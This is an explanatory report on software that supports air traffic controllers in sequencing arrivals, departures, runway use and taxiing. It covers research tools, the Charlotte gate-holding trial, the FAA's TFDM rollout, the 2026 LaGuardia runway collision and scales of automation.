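A more specific suggestion saves the controller more work, but more of its details have to be right. If the wind forecast is a little off, Flight 27 can still meet a target time, because the controller can adjust its speed again later. A turn allows much less correction. Dirkzwager, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Visual Interface for Time-Based Separation in Approach Air Traffic Control* that starting the turn toward the runway five seconds late can delay the landing by up to 14 seconds in a strong wind. The aircraft flies farther from the runway during those five seconds, then has to cover the extra distance again against the wind.

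Software can also send a target time to the aircraft. The pilots enter it in the flight computer, which adjusts the speed to meet it. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, tested this "controlled time of arrival" in exercises and flight trials. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015) put the concept at V3, the last stage before industrial development. Some research software, such as the program Zhang and colleagues tested for Singapore Changi, combines several kinds of suggestion.

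### The tools in daily use

The arrival managers and metering software now in daily use mostly suggest an order and target times. In a University of Bologna thesis, Rossi found that congested hubs across Europe had installed such systems, but controllers' low acceptance limited their use. Rossi traced the problem mainly to the interface and designed a new one.

Controllers at Heathrow have used a spacing display from NATS for aircraft on final approach since 2015. It supports time-based separation, which keeps a set time between aircraft instead of a set distance. Under the distance rule, a medium aircraft must stay 5 nautical miles behind a heavy one. At a typical landing speed, it covers that distance in 144 seconds in a light wind but takes 171 seconds in a 25-knot headwind, so the runway handles fewer aircraft. Under the time rule, the gap stays at 144 seconds, and the distance in that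 headwind shrinks to 4.2 nautical miles.

Controllers can see distance on a radar screen but not time, so the display converts time into distance. It puts a marker behind each aircraft at the minimum separation, and the next aircraft must not pass that marker. A second marker, farther back, allows for the gap shrinking because the aircraft ahead slows down first. If the following aircraft stays behind the second marker, the gap should still be long enough when the one ahead lands. NATS reported in 2017 that time-based separation had cut wind-related delay at Heathrow by 62 percent and recovered up to 44 movements (landings or take-offs) a day. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.02-01-01 Contextual Note* describes a similar tool for other European airports.

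These markers need only a table of separations, typical approach speeds and the wind, so a program can compute them without machine learning. A basic arrival manager doesn't need machine learning either, though a supplier could replace its trajectory predictor with a learned one without changing the controller's display. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions, and that current tools predict flight paths and conflicts without suggesting what to do. The second claim is too strong for arrivals, where software has suggested target times for decades. But the learned tools designed to advise approach controllers, such as ORCI and TADA, were still research projects as of the latest reports on them.

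### A display for choosing the turn

The Heathrow markers help most once an aircraft has lined up with the runway, when a controller can do little except change its speed. Dirkzwager and colleagues at TU Delft and LVNL designed a display for the earlier part of the approach. In a typical approach at Amsterdam, the aircraft first flies parallel to the runway, away from it. The controller turns it toward the final approach path at about 220 knots, then turns it again to join that path at about 180. The first turn has the larger effect on the landing time.

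When the controller selects an aircraft, the new display draws a row of dots ahead of it, one for every five seconds of flight. A dot is green if a turn there would leave a safe gap on the final approach and let the aircraft join the approach path from below, as it should, and red if not. The controller can point at a dot to see the resulting path, change the direction of the turn, and see which other aircraft causes a problem. The designers wanted to show all the options without recommending one, because earlier research had found that controllers resist automation that takes control away from them.

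The main experiment compared this display with a version of the NATS one. NATS has published little about it, so the researchers reconstructed it from NATS videos and with help from experts at LVNL. The eight participants were not professional controllers, but all had taken a five-day course in air traffic control. After 75 minutes of training, each did four runs of about 15 minutes, one with easy and one with hard traffic on each display. Every run had 11 aircraft, a 25-knot wind and simulated pilots who obeyed instantly.

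Most of the results favoured the new display, but only two differences were statistically significant. In easy traffic it reduced the spare time between aircraft, and in hard traffic aircraft joined the final approach closer to the runway. Average landing rates rose in both conditions, but with eight participants the increase could easily be due to chance. Workload did not differ significantly.

The safety results were mixed. In easy traffic, participants broke the minimum separation ten times with the new display and seven times with the NATS one. In hard traffic, they broke it two fewer times with the new display. Breaches were shorter and less severe with the new display, but some participants took more risks because they trusted the green dots. Others became more cautious when the display showed that their usual approach was unsafe. Adding a few seconds of margin to the calculation might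 prevent many of these breaches, while lowering the landing rate somewhat.

Although the designers had tried to avoid giving advice, some participants followed the predicted path as if it were an instruction. Some also paid less attention to aircraft types and to aircraft already lined up with the runway, and said they trusted the tool "to do all the thinking for them". Several participants asked for more training, which might have changed this. Still, the experiment suggests that a display that leaves every option open can narrow what people consider by making one path easier to see than the rest.

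Two working approach controllers tried both displays and disagreed. One thought the new display could be a great benefit in real operations and used it mainly to check his own plans. The other wanted only the minimum-separation marker, and argued that "more support leads to a more passive controller" who might correct problems later. The researchers expect the display to help professionals less than it helped the participants, because professionals already space aircraft well without it.

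### Learning from past approaches

ORCI, a SESAR project, also helps controllers decide when to turn an aircraft onto the final approach. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *ORCI*, the tool predicts how far apart two arrivals would be on joining the final approach if the controller began giving the turn instruction at that moment. The controller then decides whether to turn the aircraft now or wait. This leaves the controller more to decide than if the tool suggested the turn, but its usefulness still depends on an accurate prediction.

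The researchers trained ORCI's models on three months of radar data from Barcelona and three from Lisbon, keeping a quarter of the data for testing. They tried several methods, including two that combine many decision trees. CORDIS's *Optimised Runway Centreline Interception*, a page on the EU's research results service, says they chose linear regression, one of the simplest methods, for its balance of accuracy and interpretability. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so an engineer can see exactly how each input affects the prediction. The team needed separate models for the two airports because their arrival routes have different shapes.

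The average error was about 0.4 nautical miles. CORDIS's *Enhancing final approach management with AI* reports that controllers considered this a good starting point. An aircraft at 140 knots flies that distance in about ten seconds. If controllers added that much to every 3-mile gap to be safe, the landing rate would fall from 46 an hour to 41. They already leave some margin for errors in their own judgment, so ORCI would help only if its errors were smaller than theirs. The average also gives little information about occasional large errors, which matter most when aircraft are close together.

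The 0.4-mile figure predates the main trials. The team planned to run simulations with working controllers, for Barcelona in June and July 2025 and for Lisbon in September and October, and expected results in early 2026. The project has since produced a final research report, and CORDIS lists an economic evaluation of the tool at technology readiness level 2, on a nine-level scale where 9 means proven in operation.

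A related project, TADA, goes further than ORCI. Its assistant takes the sequence from an arrival manager and works out a route, speeds, altitudes and target times that would let each aircraft follow it. It also detects aircraft that stray from the plan and shows the controller when to act. The developers are training it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and is rewarded for good outcomes. According to CORDIS's *Terminal Airspace Digital Assistant*, controllers in workshops said they wanted decision support at most, which is level 1 on the automation scale in Europe's ATM Master Plan. By August 2025 the team had completed one of three planned validation exercises, and the others were due by May 2026.

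### A digital assistant for a small airport

The Arrival digital assistant with COnflict Prevention (ACOP) orders arrivals and tries to keep them from getting too close on the way. Nebula and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Assistant for Arrival Scheduling with Conflict Prevention Capabilities*, tested it on 1,000 simulated arrivals at Olbia in Sardinia. When an aircraft enters the area, ACOP looks for the combination of order and routes that gives the earliest total arrival times. It also measures how similar the routes are to avoid plans likely to bring aircraft into conflict.

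A second part of the program deals with the conflicts that remain. It first tries slowing one aircraft by 10 to 30 knots, choosing the amount by a method developed through reinforcement learning on randomly generated pairs of aircraft. If that will not work, it holds the higher aircraft at its altitude until the danger has passed. It never suggests a turn to resolve a conflict, so the aircraft stay on known routes.

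ACOP saved an average of 1.44 minutes per flight compared with first come, first served, or about 24 hours in total. Predicted conflicts fell from 175 to 119, and the share that the program could resolve rose from 92 to 99 percent, leaving one unresolved conflict instead of about 14. In that one case, both aircraft were already manoeuvring to avoid others, and the program can only handle conflicts in pairs.

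These are large gains, but the simulation left out much of what makes arrivals difficult. It had no wind, departures or emergencies, and the program received perfect data. In the main test, the simulated aircraft followed the program's instructions at once. Olbia has fewer than two arrivals an hour in the historical data, so the researchers had to invent heavier traffic and could not usefully compare the program with what controllers there had done. They did not measure whether controllers would accept ACOP or how it would affect their workload.

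One of the same researchers later worked on explaining a learned agent's choices. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained an agent to steer a single aircraft around a circular no-fly zone on a grid 40 nautical miles wide. At each step the agent could turn five degrees left, turn five degrees right or go straight. A chart showed which inputs most influenced the agent's estimate of how good its best action was. The most influential input was the zone's position when the aircraft was near the no-fly zone, and the target near the end.

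A controller would need more than the chart to check a suggestion, because it shows that the no-fly zone mattered but not why the agent went left around it instead of right. Mehmeti and colleagues plan to add explanations of what would have happened under a different choice, and to try more realistic traffic. No controllers took part in the study, and it used only one aircraft, so there was no landing order to explain.

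### Predicting a go-around

A go-around can disrupt the landing sequence within seconds, and the climbing aircraft may head toward one that has just taken off. With a few minutes' warning, a tower controller could hold back a departure or leave more room. SafeOPS, a SESAR project that was due to end in late 2022, used machine learning to predict go-arounds and asked controllers what kind of prediction would be useful.

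CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* reports that controllers were willing to accept a tool that missed some go-arounds, provided that its predictions carried 90 percent confidence. This makes sense, because a missed prediction leaves the controller no worse off than today, while a false one can waste a landing or take-off slot. The standard is very hard to meet because go-arounds are rare.

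Suppose 3 in every 1,000 approaches end in a go-around, and a tool predicts half of them. In 100,000 approaches, it would predict 150 of the 300 go-arounds. For nine in ten of its warnings to be right, it could give only about 17 false ones, or about one for every 6,000 normal landings. If it wrongly flagged just 1 percent of normal landings, it would give almost 1,000 false warnings, and only 13 percent of its warnings would be right. A developer could therefore report a tool as 99 percent accurate when it falls far short of what the controllers asked for.

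### Software that gives the instructions itself

In Project Bluebird, a British collaboration between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, software agents direct simulated aircraft with no controller to accept or reject each instruction. The airspace is an en route sector instead of the approach to an airport, so the results are of little use for assessing landing sequences. But they give a good idea of how far software is from doing a controller's job alone.

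Carvell and colleagues tested two agents on exams from NATS's basic course for trainee controllers. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts and from training materials. Falcon repeatedly adjusts the planned paths of all aircraft to find safe and efficient ones. Neither learns from data in the way ORCI does. Each agent handled three half-hour exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. An instructor watched and graded the agent, and a separate assessor made the final decision.

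In January 2025, Hawk failed in all four areas tested: safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. Falcon passed only in coordination. The developers used the instructors' comments to revise Hawk, for example by making it detect conflicts earlier. When they tested it again in August, it passed everything except safety.

Hawk and Falcon both kept aircraft the required distance apart, so an evaluation that counted only losses of separation would have given them perfect scores. They failed on safety because they did not always ensure separation, as NATS teaches controllers to do. Ensuring separation means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow. A trainee might clear an aircraft to climb only to 1,000 feet below another, so that the two stay separated even if the radio fails. The instructors found one unsafe clearance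 by Hawk and six cases in which it had not ensured separation.

The grading seems reasonably reliable. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. They agreed fairly well, scoring 0.64 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and were as consistent about the agents as about the trainees. However, the exams cover only the first stage of a controller's training. The agents sent instructions through a software interface instead of speaking to pilots, and the researchers fixed most of the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance.

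A newer agent, Mallard, tries to deal with the safety problem by simulating every plan before acting on it. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that it looks up to an hour ahead and checks what would happen if the wind changed, a pilot responded late or the radio failed for 15 minutes. When it finds a conflict, it tries a ranked list of standard solutions, such as moving the aircraft to parallel lanes or sending one of them lower, and simulates the whole sector again. If the change has caused a new conflict, Mallard tries to solve that one too, making up to three changes in a row before going back to try something else.

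Mallard can do this quickly because it works only in airspace with fixed, satellite-guided lanes. It is not designed for severe weather that forces aircraft off those lanes, and it may not be able to handle dense groups of aircraft. If it finds no safe plan, it sends the conflicting aircraft to free altitudes and alerts a human controller, who then has to take over one of the hardest situations at short notice. British controllers who reviewed its logic found it broadly similar to their own, and it resolved conflicts in a small set of simple scenarios. Kent and colleagues had not yet tested it on the full NATS exercises.

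Mallard is not intended to replace controllers. In the display proposed for everyday use, it would show its planned paths and a list of clearances ready to issue, and a controller would review each clearance before it went to the pilot.

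## Suggestions for departures, runways and taxiways

Departure managers suggest a take-off order and when each aircraft should leave its gate. They largely make use of the fact that a departing aircraft that is too early for its place in the order can wait at the gate with its main engines off, whereas an early arrival has to lose the time in the air. Other programs suggest which runway an aircraft should use and how it should get there.

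### Why a wait at the gate need not delay take-off

Suppose five aircraft are ready to leave at 10:00. Each needs ten minutes to taxi to the runway, which can take one departure every two minutes. If all five start taxiing then, they reach the runway together at 10:10 and take off at two-minute intervals until 10:18. Together they queue for 20 minutes with their engines running.

A controller could instead let one aircraft leave its gate every two minutes. Each would then reach the runway as its turn came, and all five would take off at the same times as before. The 20 minutes of waiting would happen at the gates.

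This works for any number of aircraft. Let rₖ be the time at which aircraft k is ready, cₖ its taxi time and s the gap between take-offs. Its take-off time is

tₖ = max(rₖ + cₖ, tₖ₋₁ + s)

and the latest it can leave the gate is tₖ − cₖ. That is never earlier than rₖ, so the aircraft is always ready by then, and it reaches the runway exactly at tₖ. The hold uses up only time that the aircraft would have spent in the queue.

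The argument assumes everyone knows the taxi times exactly. If the third aircraft takes 13 minutes instead of ten, it reaches the runway at 10:17, three minutes after its turn, and no other aircraft is there to use the runway at 10:14. The last take-off then moves from 10:18 to 10:20. If all five had left at 10:00, the slow aircraft would have arrived at 10:13, in time for its turn.

Departure managers therefore deliberately keep a short queue at the runway. In this table, each aircraft's target is to reach the runway four minutes before its turn, or as close to that as its ready time allows.

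| Aircraft | Take-off | Queue if all leave at 10:00 | Leaves gate, exact hold | Leaves gate, four-minute buffer | Queue with buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:10 | 0 min | 10:00 | 10:00 | 0 min |
| B | 10:12 | 2 min | 10:02 | 10:00 | 2 min |
| C | 10:14 | 4 min | 10:04 | 10:00 | 4 min |
| D | 10:16 | 6 min | 10:06 | 10:02 | 4 min |
| E | 10:18 | 8 min | 10:08 | 10:04 | 4 min |
| Total | | 20 min | | | 14 min |

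With the buffer, C's slow taxi delays nobody, but only six of the 20 minutes of waiting move to the gate. The buffer matters less in a long queue. With fifteen aircraft, 156 of the 210 minutes of waiting would still move to the gate. Gate holding is therefore most useful at the busiest times and hardly worth doing otherwise.

Holding aircraft at the gate also has drawbacks that don't appear in the table. A held aircraft may block an arriving one. Airlines usually measure departure punctuality at the gate, so a held flight can count as late even though it takes off when it would have anyway. A held aircraft must also keep its place in the take-off order. If places went to whoever reached the runway first, an airline that accepted a hold would lose out to one that left early. Assigning places by ready time solves this but rewards airlines for reporting that their aircraft are ready before they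 are.

### From ready time to gate release

Flight 52 is an invented departure from a busy airport with one runway. A departure manager needs four times for it:

- **Ready time:** the airline expects the doors to be closed and the tug attached at 17:20.
- **Taxi time:** the software predicts 12 minutes from this gate, so the flight could take off at 17:32 at the earliest.
- **Take-off slot:** the software finds the first suitable place in the sequence at 17:41.
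- **Gate release time:** subtracting 12 minutes of taxiing and a three-minute buffer from 17:41 gives 17:26.

European airports call the ready time the "target off-block time" and the gate release time the "target start-up approval time". The ready time is often the least reliable input because it depends on bags, fuel and late passengers. Airlines know more about these than the tower, so departure managers work much better when airlines share their data. Taxi time varies with the gate, the runway, the traffic and whether the aircraft needs de-icing.

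To choose a take-off slot, the software has to leave wake separation behind the previous take-off, and usually a longer gap if both aircraft will follow the same departure route. It also has to fit the take-off around landings and keep to any departure time that flow managers have assigned.

If Flight 52's crew calls at 17:20, the controller can tell them to expect to leave in six minutes. The controller can also ignore the suggestion and release them at once. The flight would then reach the runway at 17:32 and probably wait nine minutes there, which wastes fuel and takes up room on the taxiway but isn't dangerous.

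A delay does more harm when the airline reports it late. If the airline reports by 17:25 that loading will take another 15 minutes, the software can offer the 17:41 take-off slot to another flight. After 17:29, an aircraft at a gate 12 minutes from the runway could not get there in time to use the slot.

### The trial at Charlotte

NASA tested these ideas on live traffic at Charlotte, North Carolina, in a project called Airspace Technology Demonstration 2 (ATD-2). The test ran from September 2017 to May 2021, according to the airport's announcement (CLT, 2021). Its users included the FAA's tower, the en route center in Washington and the airport's ramp tower. The ramp tower directs aircraft around the gates, so many of the suggestions about when to leave a gate went to its staff instead of FAA controllers.

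ATD-2 held aircraft at the gate when it predicted a long queue. It also helped controllers schedule departures that had to merge into a stream of aircraft already in cruise. Such a flight needs a take-off time that fits a gap in the stream. Controllers had traditionally arranged these times by phone, but ATD-2 let them request one electronically and ask for a better one if a gap opened up. Between November 2017 and July 2019, this saved 357 hours of delay on 2,684 flights, or about eight minutes each.

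ATD-2 saved more than 1.1 million gallons of fuel and 933 hours of flight delay over the whole trial, according to *Ground efficiency helps sustainable operations*, an article from CANSO, the trade association for air traffic service providers. The fuel saving is substantial, but the delay saving comes to only about 42 minutes a day across the entire airport. This is not very surprising, because gate holding moves a wait to the gate without shortening it. Most of the hours saved more likely came from the renegotiated take-off times.

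Both totals are estimates, because nobody can observe how long a held aircraft would otherwise have queued. CANSO also credits the project with saving 11,600 tons of carbon dioxide, but this is not separate evidence because it follows from the fuel figure, at about 21 pounds of carbon dioxide per gallon.

The trial had no control group. In 2018, 63.9 percent of arriving flights reached their gates on time, up from 61.0 percent in 2017. In two of the day's waves of connecting flights, the share rose from 67.9 to 71.9 percent. These increases are weak evidence that held aircraft did not block arrivals, because a change in weather or airline schedules could easily move the figures by a few points from one year to the next. The pandemic also cut traffic in the last year of the trial, so there were probably fewer long queues to manage. The airport's ramp tower went on to use the software full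 time.

### The FAA's version, still arriving

The FAA is bringing the same method into its own towers through the Terminal Flight Data Manager (TFDM). The system replaces the paper flight strips on which controllers keep notes about each aircraft with electronic ones, which give the software an up-to-date record of what each aircraft is doing. According to the FAA's *TFDM Surface Metering*, a scheduling tool runs all the time, while metering (controlled release from the gate) runs only when demand exceeds capacity.

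Few airports have the full system. The FAA's *TFDM Implementation Map and Timeline*, updated in September 2025, lists 49 sites, of which 27 will get the full system and 22 mainly the electronic strips. According to the FAA's *Terminal Flight Data Manager (TFDM)*, the agency chose Leidos in 2016 to build TFDM and planned to begin metering in 2024. By March 2024, seven towers had electronic strips and Charlotte was due to begin metering that May, according to the FAA's *NAC Meeting Presentation* (2024). A few months later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found the program almost three years late and 20 percent over budget, AIN (2024) reported.

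In early 2026, Reagan National in Washington became one of ten airports using TFDM, according to Particle News' *FAA replaces paper flight strips with digital system at Reagan National tower*. Leidos told Passenger Terminal Today that this installation took 45 percent less time than the usual 18 months, which would be about ten months. An airport can use TFDM without metering, so some of the ten may not hold aircraft at the gate. The FAA now says it is reviewing its TFDM plan and will update the list of sites and dates.

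Other modernisation projects may also take controllers' attention away from TFDM. The GAO found 11,389 separate project schedules in the first phase of the FAA's wider modernisation. It also found that different projects were due at the same sites, and that there was generally no effort to limit the disruption to controllers.

An FAA presentation (2025) reported positive feedback from airports with the full system and from those with only the strips. It recommended more strips-only installations and argued that any formal analysis should count the value of shared data as well as the savings from metering. Counting shared data seems right, since an airline that can see the tower's plan can adjust its own. But user feedback is weaker evidence than measurement, and for now the Charlotte trial gives better evidence of what metering can save.

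### Fitting take-offs between landings

At many airports, landings and take-offs share a runway. With Balakrishnan and Chandran's separations, one take-off needs 135 seconds between landings, 75 before it and 60 after. If the usual gap between landings is 90 seconds and take-offs can follow each other after 60, the choice of pattern makes a large difference:

| Pattern | Landings per hour | Take-offs per hour |
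|---|---|---|
| Landings only | 40 | 0 |
| A take-off in every other gap | 32 | 16 |
| A take-off in every gap | 27 | 27 |
| Two take-offs in every gap | 18 | 37 |

The total rises from 40 to about 55 an hour as take-offs fill more of the gaps. The best row depends on how many aircraft are waiting to land and to take off. If 30 aircraft want to land and 20 want to take off in the next hour, controllers could handle all of them by using every other gap for take-offs for about 37 minutes and every gap for the rest of the hour. Software that plans arrivals and departures together can count both queues, propose such a mix and revise it as the queues change.

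The gap is difficult to provide because the approach controller has to start creating the extra room perhaps ten minutes or more before the landing. At 140 knots, a 135-second gap is 5.25 nautical miles, compared with the usual 3.5.

The spacing of arrivals has to depend on departures, which are harder to predict than arrivals. For example, Flight 52 could use its 17:41 slot if one aircraft landed at 17:39:45 and the next at 17:42. The approach controller might start to open that gap at about 17:28, two minutes after Flight 52 leaves its gate. If its tug then breaks down, another departure might use the gap. If none does, the runway is idle for 45 seconds longer than necessary, which is half the normal time between landings.

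The tower controller still decides whether the take-off goes ahead. If the landing aircraft misses its exit and spends another 20 seconds on the runway, the take-off would leave only 40 seconds before the next landing. The controller then has to hold the departure, even if the plan proposed the take-off.

Aimee, the camera system that NATS has tested at Heathrow, helps with one part of that decision, which is whether the landing aircraft has left the runway. Heathrow's tower is 87 metres tall, and its top can be inside low cloud while the runway is visible from the ground. Controllers then have to rely on radar and leave more room between landings. When NATS announced trials in 2019, it said this reduced landing capacity by about a fifth, which would be eight landings an hour at an airport that normally handles 40.

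Aimee only reports whether the runway is clear, and the controller still decides what to do. A reliable report could make it safe to return to the normal gap between landings. In the 2019 trial, the software observed real landings, but controllers did not act on its output. As of 2026, it is not established whether Heathrow's controllers rely on Aimee for live traffic, or how much of the lost fifth of landing capacity it would recover.

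### Which runway, and which direction

At an airport with several runways, software can also suggest which one an aircraft should use. An aircraft might face a ten-minute taxi and an eight-minute queue for the nearer runway, or a 15-minute taxi and a two-minute queue for the farther one. It would take off after 18 minutes from the nearer runway and 17 from the farther one, so a program that minimises delay would pick the farther one.

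Gate holding changes that comparison. If the aircraft can wait at the gate instead of in the queue, its engines run for ten minutes on the way to the near runway and 15 on the way to the far one. Using the far runway would let it take off a minute earlier but add five minutes of engine time. The software also has to consider where the flight is going, because an aircraft that turns north from the southern runway may cross the path of departures from the northern one. Runway length and the aircraft's weight can rule out a runway.

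Aircraft normally land and take off into the wind, so when the wind shifts enough, the airport has to use its runways in the opposite direction. Arrivals lining up at one end then have to go to the other, and departures already taxiing may be heading for the wrong end. Software can compare the wind forecast with the expected traffic and suggest a time for the change.

The delay caused by changing runway direction depends heavily on when the change is made. Suppose it stops landings for eight minutes at an airport that can handle 40 an hour. If 25 aircraft an hour are arriving, about three have to wait, and the airport clears the backlog in 13 minutes. If 38 an hour are arriving, about five have to wait, and the backlog lasts two and a half hours because there is room for only two extra landings an hour. Changing direction half an hour early, during a lull, could prevent a lot of delay. But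 if the wind doesn't shift as forecast, aircraft may face too strong a tailwind, and the airport has to change back.

### Routes along the taxiways

A taxi-route program treats the taxiways as a network of junctions and the stretches between them. It estimates how long an aircraft will take to cover each stretch and searches for the quickest route. It also has to check the other traffic, because two aircraft may reach a junction together, or one may need to pass behind a gate just as another is pushing back. Some taxiways are too narrow for the largest aircraft, and some routes cross a runway in use.

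Head-on conflicts are especially awkward because an airliner normally can't back up without a tug. If two aircraft are routed along the same 600-metre taxiway in opposite directions, one has to wait 78 seconds while the other taxis through at 15 knots. A 200-metre detour would take only 26 seconds. The program should suggest the detour, provided it detects the conflict before the aircraft passes the last turning.

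These plans depend on taxi speed. If the aircraft on the taxiway moves at 10 knots instead of 15, it needs 117 seconds instead of 78, and every plan that relied on the taxiway being free after 78 seconds is wrong. Pilots choose their own taxi speed within limits, and a controller cannot keep adjusting the speeds of twenty aircraft by radio.

ASTAIR (Auto-Steer Taxi at Airport) is a SESAR project, led by the French civil aviation university ENAC, that tries to control speeds as well as routes. One motive is engine-off taxiing, in which a tug tows an aircraft most of the way to the runway while the aircraft's main engines are off. This saves fuel but adds traffic, because every tug has to come back. According to CORDIS, the aim is an AI that plans conflict-free movements for arrivals and departures together and manages routine ones on the operator's behalf.

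The project goes well beyond suggestions, since its objective, also on CORDIS, includes software that gives clearances to vehicles on aprons and taxiways and controls a fleet of autonomous tugs. In an interview with SESAR JU, the coordinator, Cousy, described a future in which AI carries out routine tasks under human supervision, while people and software work together on unexpected events. The controller would no longer accept or reject each route, and would have to notice when to stop a movement already under way.

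The ASTAIR team began with workshops and interviews about which tasks to automate and how far. In May 2025 it held a five-day simulation session with scenarios based on Paris Charles de Gaulle and Amsterdam Schiphol, including some unexpected events. ENAC's *ASTAIR project* (2025) states that the session was meant to gather feedback, not to measure performance. The results can therefore help the designers improve the tool, but they are not yet evidence that it would shorten taxi times or reduce conflicts.

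### The collision at LaGuardia

On the night of March 22, 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at LaGuardia in New York hit a fire truck that a controller had cleared to cross the same runway. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital. The truck was leading a group of seven vehicles to another aircraft, whose crew had declared an emergency near a terminal less than six minutes earlier.

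The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), from the US accident investigation board, sets out the last minutes to the second:

| Time | Event | Position of the jet |
|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | The tower controller clears the jet to land | About 5 miles from the runway |
| 23:36:51 | Red lights come on where the taxiway meets the runway | 1.2 nautical miles from the crossing |
| 23:37:04 | The controller clears the truck and the vehicles behind it to cross | About 4,400 feet from the crossing |
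| 23:37:07 | The truck's crew repeats the clearance and starts to move | About 3,700 feet away |
| 23:37:12 | The controller begins an instruction to another aircraft, then tells the truck to stop | About 2,550 feet away |
| 23:37:20 | The controller tells the truck to stop again | On the runway, braking |
| 23:37:21 | The red lights go out | On the runway |
| About 23:37:24 | Collision | At the crossing |

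The truck kept accelerating after the first call to stop. By the second call, it was just over 100 feet from the runway and moving at 29 miles an hour, so a driver who took a second to react would have had about 60 feet left to stop. The truck's turret operator told investigators that he heard "stop stop stop" but didn't know whom it was for until he heard the truck's call sign. He then noticed that they had already entered the runway.

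**The controllers' warning system** gave no alert. LaGuardia's ASDE-X combines radar, transponder signals and other data to show traffic on the ground, and it warns the tower when it predicts a runway conflict. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, and they were so close together that their radar returns kept merging and separating. The display showed two targets instead of seven, and the system could not establish a reliable track for the truck to compare with the jet's.

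The red lights did work. They come on automatically when an aircraft is about to land, which requires the system to track only the aircraft. They had been on for 13 seconds when the controller gave the crossing clearance, and they stayed on until the truck reached the edge of the runway. They went out about three seconds before the collision, as designed, since the lights at each crossing go off two or three seconds before a landing aircraft gets there. The truck carried a tablet that showed nearby traffic and could warn the crew that they were approaching a runway, but it could not detect an impending collision.

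A transponder would probably have let ASDE-X track the truck. It is less clear that an alert would have prevented the crash. The truck began to move at 23:37:07, and the controller was already trying to stop it about five seconds later. An alert based on the truck's movement might not have come much sooner.

After the accident, the FAA (2026) sped up a $16.5 million plan to put transponders on about 1,900 of its own vehicles, but the truck at LaGuardia belonged to the Port Authority. The FAA can only encourage airports to equip their vehicles, for which federal grants are available, and more than 50 airports had shown interest by May. The agency is also giving 220 more airports a system that shows controllers where ground traffic is. It had installed 100 by September, according to *FAA Deploys 100th Surface Surveillance System in ATC Modernization Push* (Walsh, 2026).

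Another approach is to warn the people in danger directly. Honeywell's SURF-A gives pilots a spoken and visual warning when they are on a collision course near a runway. Daleo (2026), in *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles*, reported a plan to study it at three airports.

### Would a sequencing tool have helped?

In one sense the controller made a sequencing error. The jet and the truck both needed the runway, and the truck should have waited another 20 seconds or so for the jet to pass.

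But a current arrival or departure manager would almost certainly have made no difference. These programs order aircraft, which was not the problem here, and they do not plan for fire trucks responding to an emergency. An arrival manager would normally have fixed the jet's place in the landing order well before the other crew declared the emergency. Even a perfect target landing time does not stop a controller from clearing a vehicle onto the runway.

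A sequencing tool might have helped indirectly. Delays had pushed the number of flights after 10 p.m. to more than double the schedule, according to figures from the analytics firm Cirium published by Newsday. Better planning earlier in the evening could perhaps have left the tower with fewer aircraft to handle during the emergency. This is speculation about the controllers' workload and does not address whether a program would have spotted the conflict.

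Researchers could design a planner that treats every runway crossing as a use of the runway, with its own place in the sequence. It would have put the truck after the jet. But to use it, the controller would have had to enter the request and read the answer before replying on the radio, while handling two frequencies because a colleague was busy with the emergency.

Some European tower systems compare clearances instead of positions, which fits this accident better. If a controller enters permission to cross a runway on which an aircraft already has permission to land, the software warns the controller at once. At LaGuardia, that warning could have come at 23:37:04, before the truck moved, and would not have required a transponder. The controller would still have had to enter the clearance as well as speak it, and the software would have given an alert instead of a suggestion.

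The investigation board has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary report does not explain why the controller cleared the truck to cross, or why the truck's crew drove past red lights. Staffing is also in dispute. The report says that two controllers were on duty, as scheduled for that shift. According to KSL's *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash*, an unnamed source told CNN in August that two others had left early that night and that the FAA was considering disciplinary action. The controllers' union would not confirm this. CNN did not expect the final report for at least another six months, which would mean late February 2027 at the earliest.

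## The controller's work: what changes and what stays

Software that suggests a landing order does part of the work that a controller would otherwise do alone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such work into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

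An approach controller gathers information from the radar screen, the flight plans and the radio. The controller then interprets it, for example by working out that an aircraft from the north will reach the final approach 20 seconds before one from the west. Next, the controller chooses a landing order and a way to achieve it, and acts by telling pilots to turn, slow down or descend.

An arrival manager takes over much of the work of interpreting traffic, because it predicts landing times for every aircraft at once. It also makes some of the choices, but usually leaves turns and speeds to the controller. The controller gathers information much as before and still carries out the plan by radio.

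Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale for the choosing stage. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the human. Sequencing tools mostly fall in the lower half. At level 2 the computer shows all the options, at level 4 it suggests one, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. The TU Delft display, with its row of dots for possible turns, is close to level 2, while an arrival manager that shows a single order is at level 4.

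Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work instead of simply removing some of it. A tool that does a third of a controller's planning therefore won't necessarily save a third of the planning time, because the controller has to deal with the result.

### Where a suggestion falls on EASA's scale

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own scale for systems that use machine learning. The latest completed version is in Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024. A system's level depends mainly on who makes a decision and who carries it out.

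| What happens | Who decides | Who carries it out | EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software shows when each aircraft is likely to land | Controller | Controller | 1A |
| The software shows a proposed landing order | Controller | Controller | 1B |
| The controller accepts a speed with one click, then tells the pilot | Controller | Controller | 1B |
| The controller accepts a speed with one click, and the software sends it to the aircraft | Controller | Software | 2A |
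| The software chooses and sends an instruction, and the controller watches and can override it | Software | Software | 2A or 2B |
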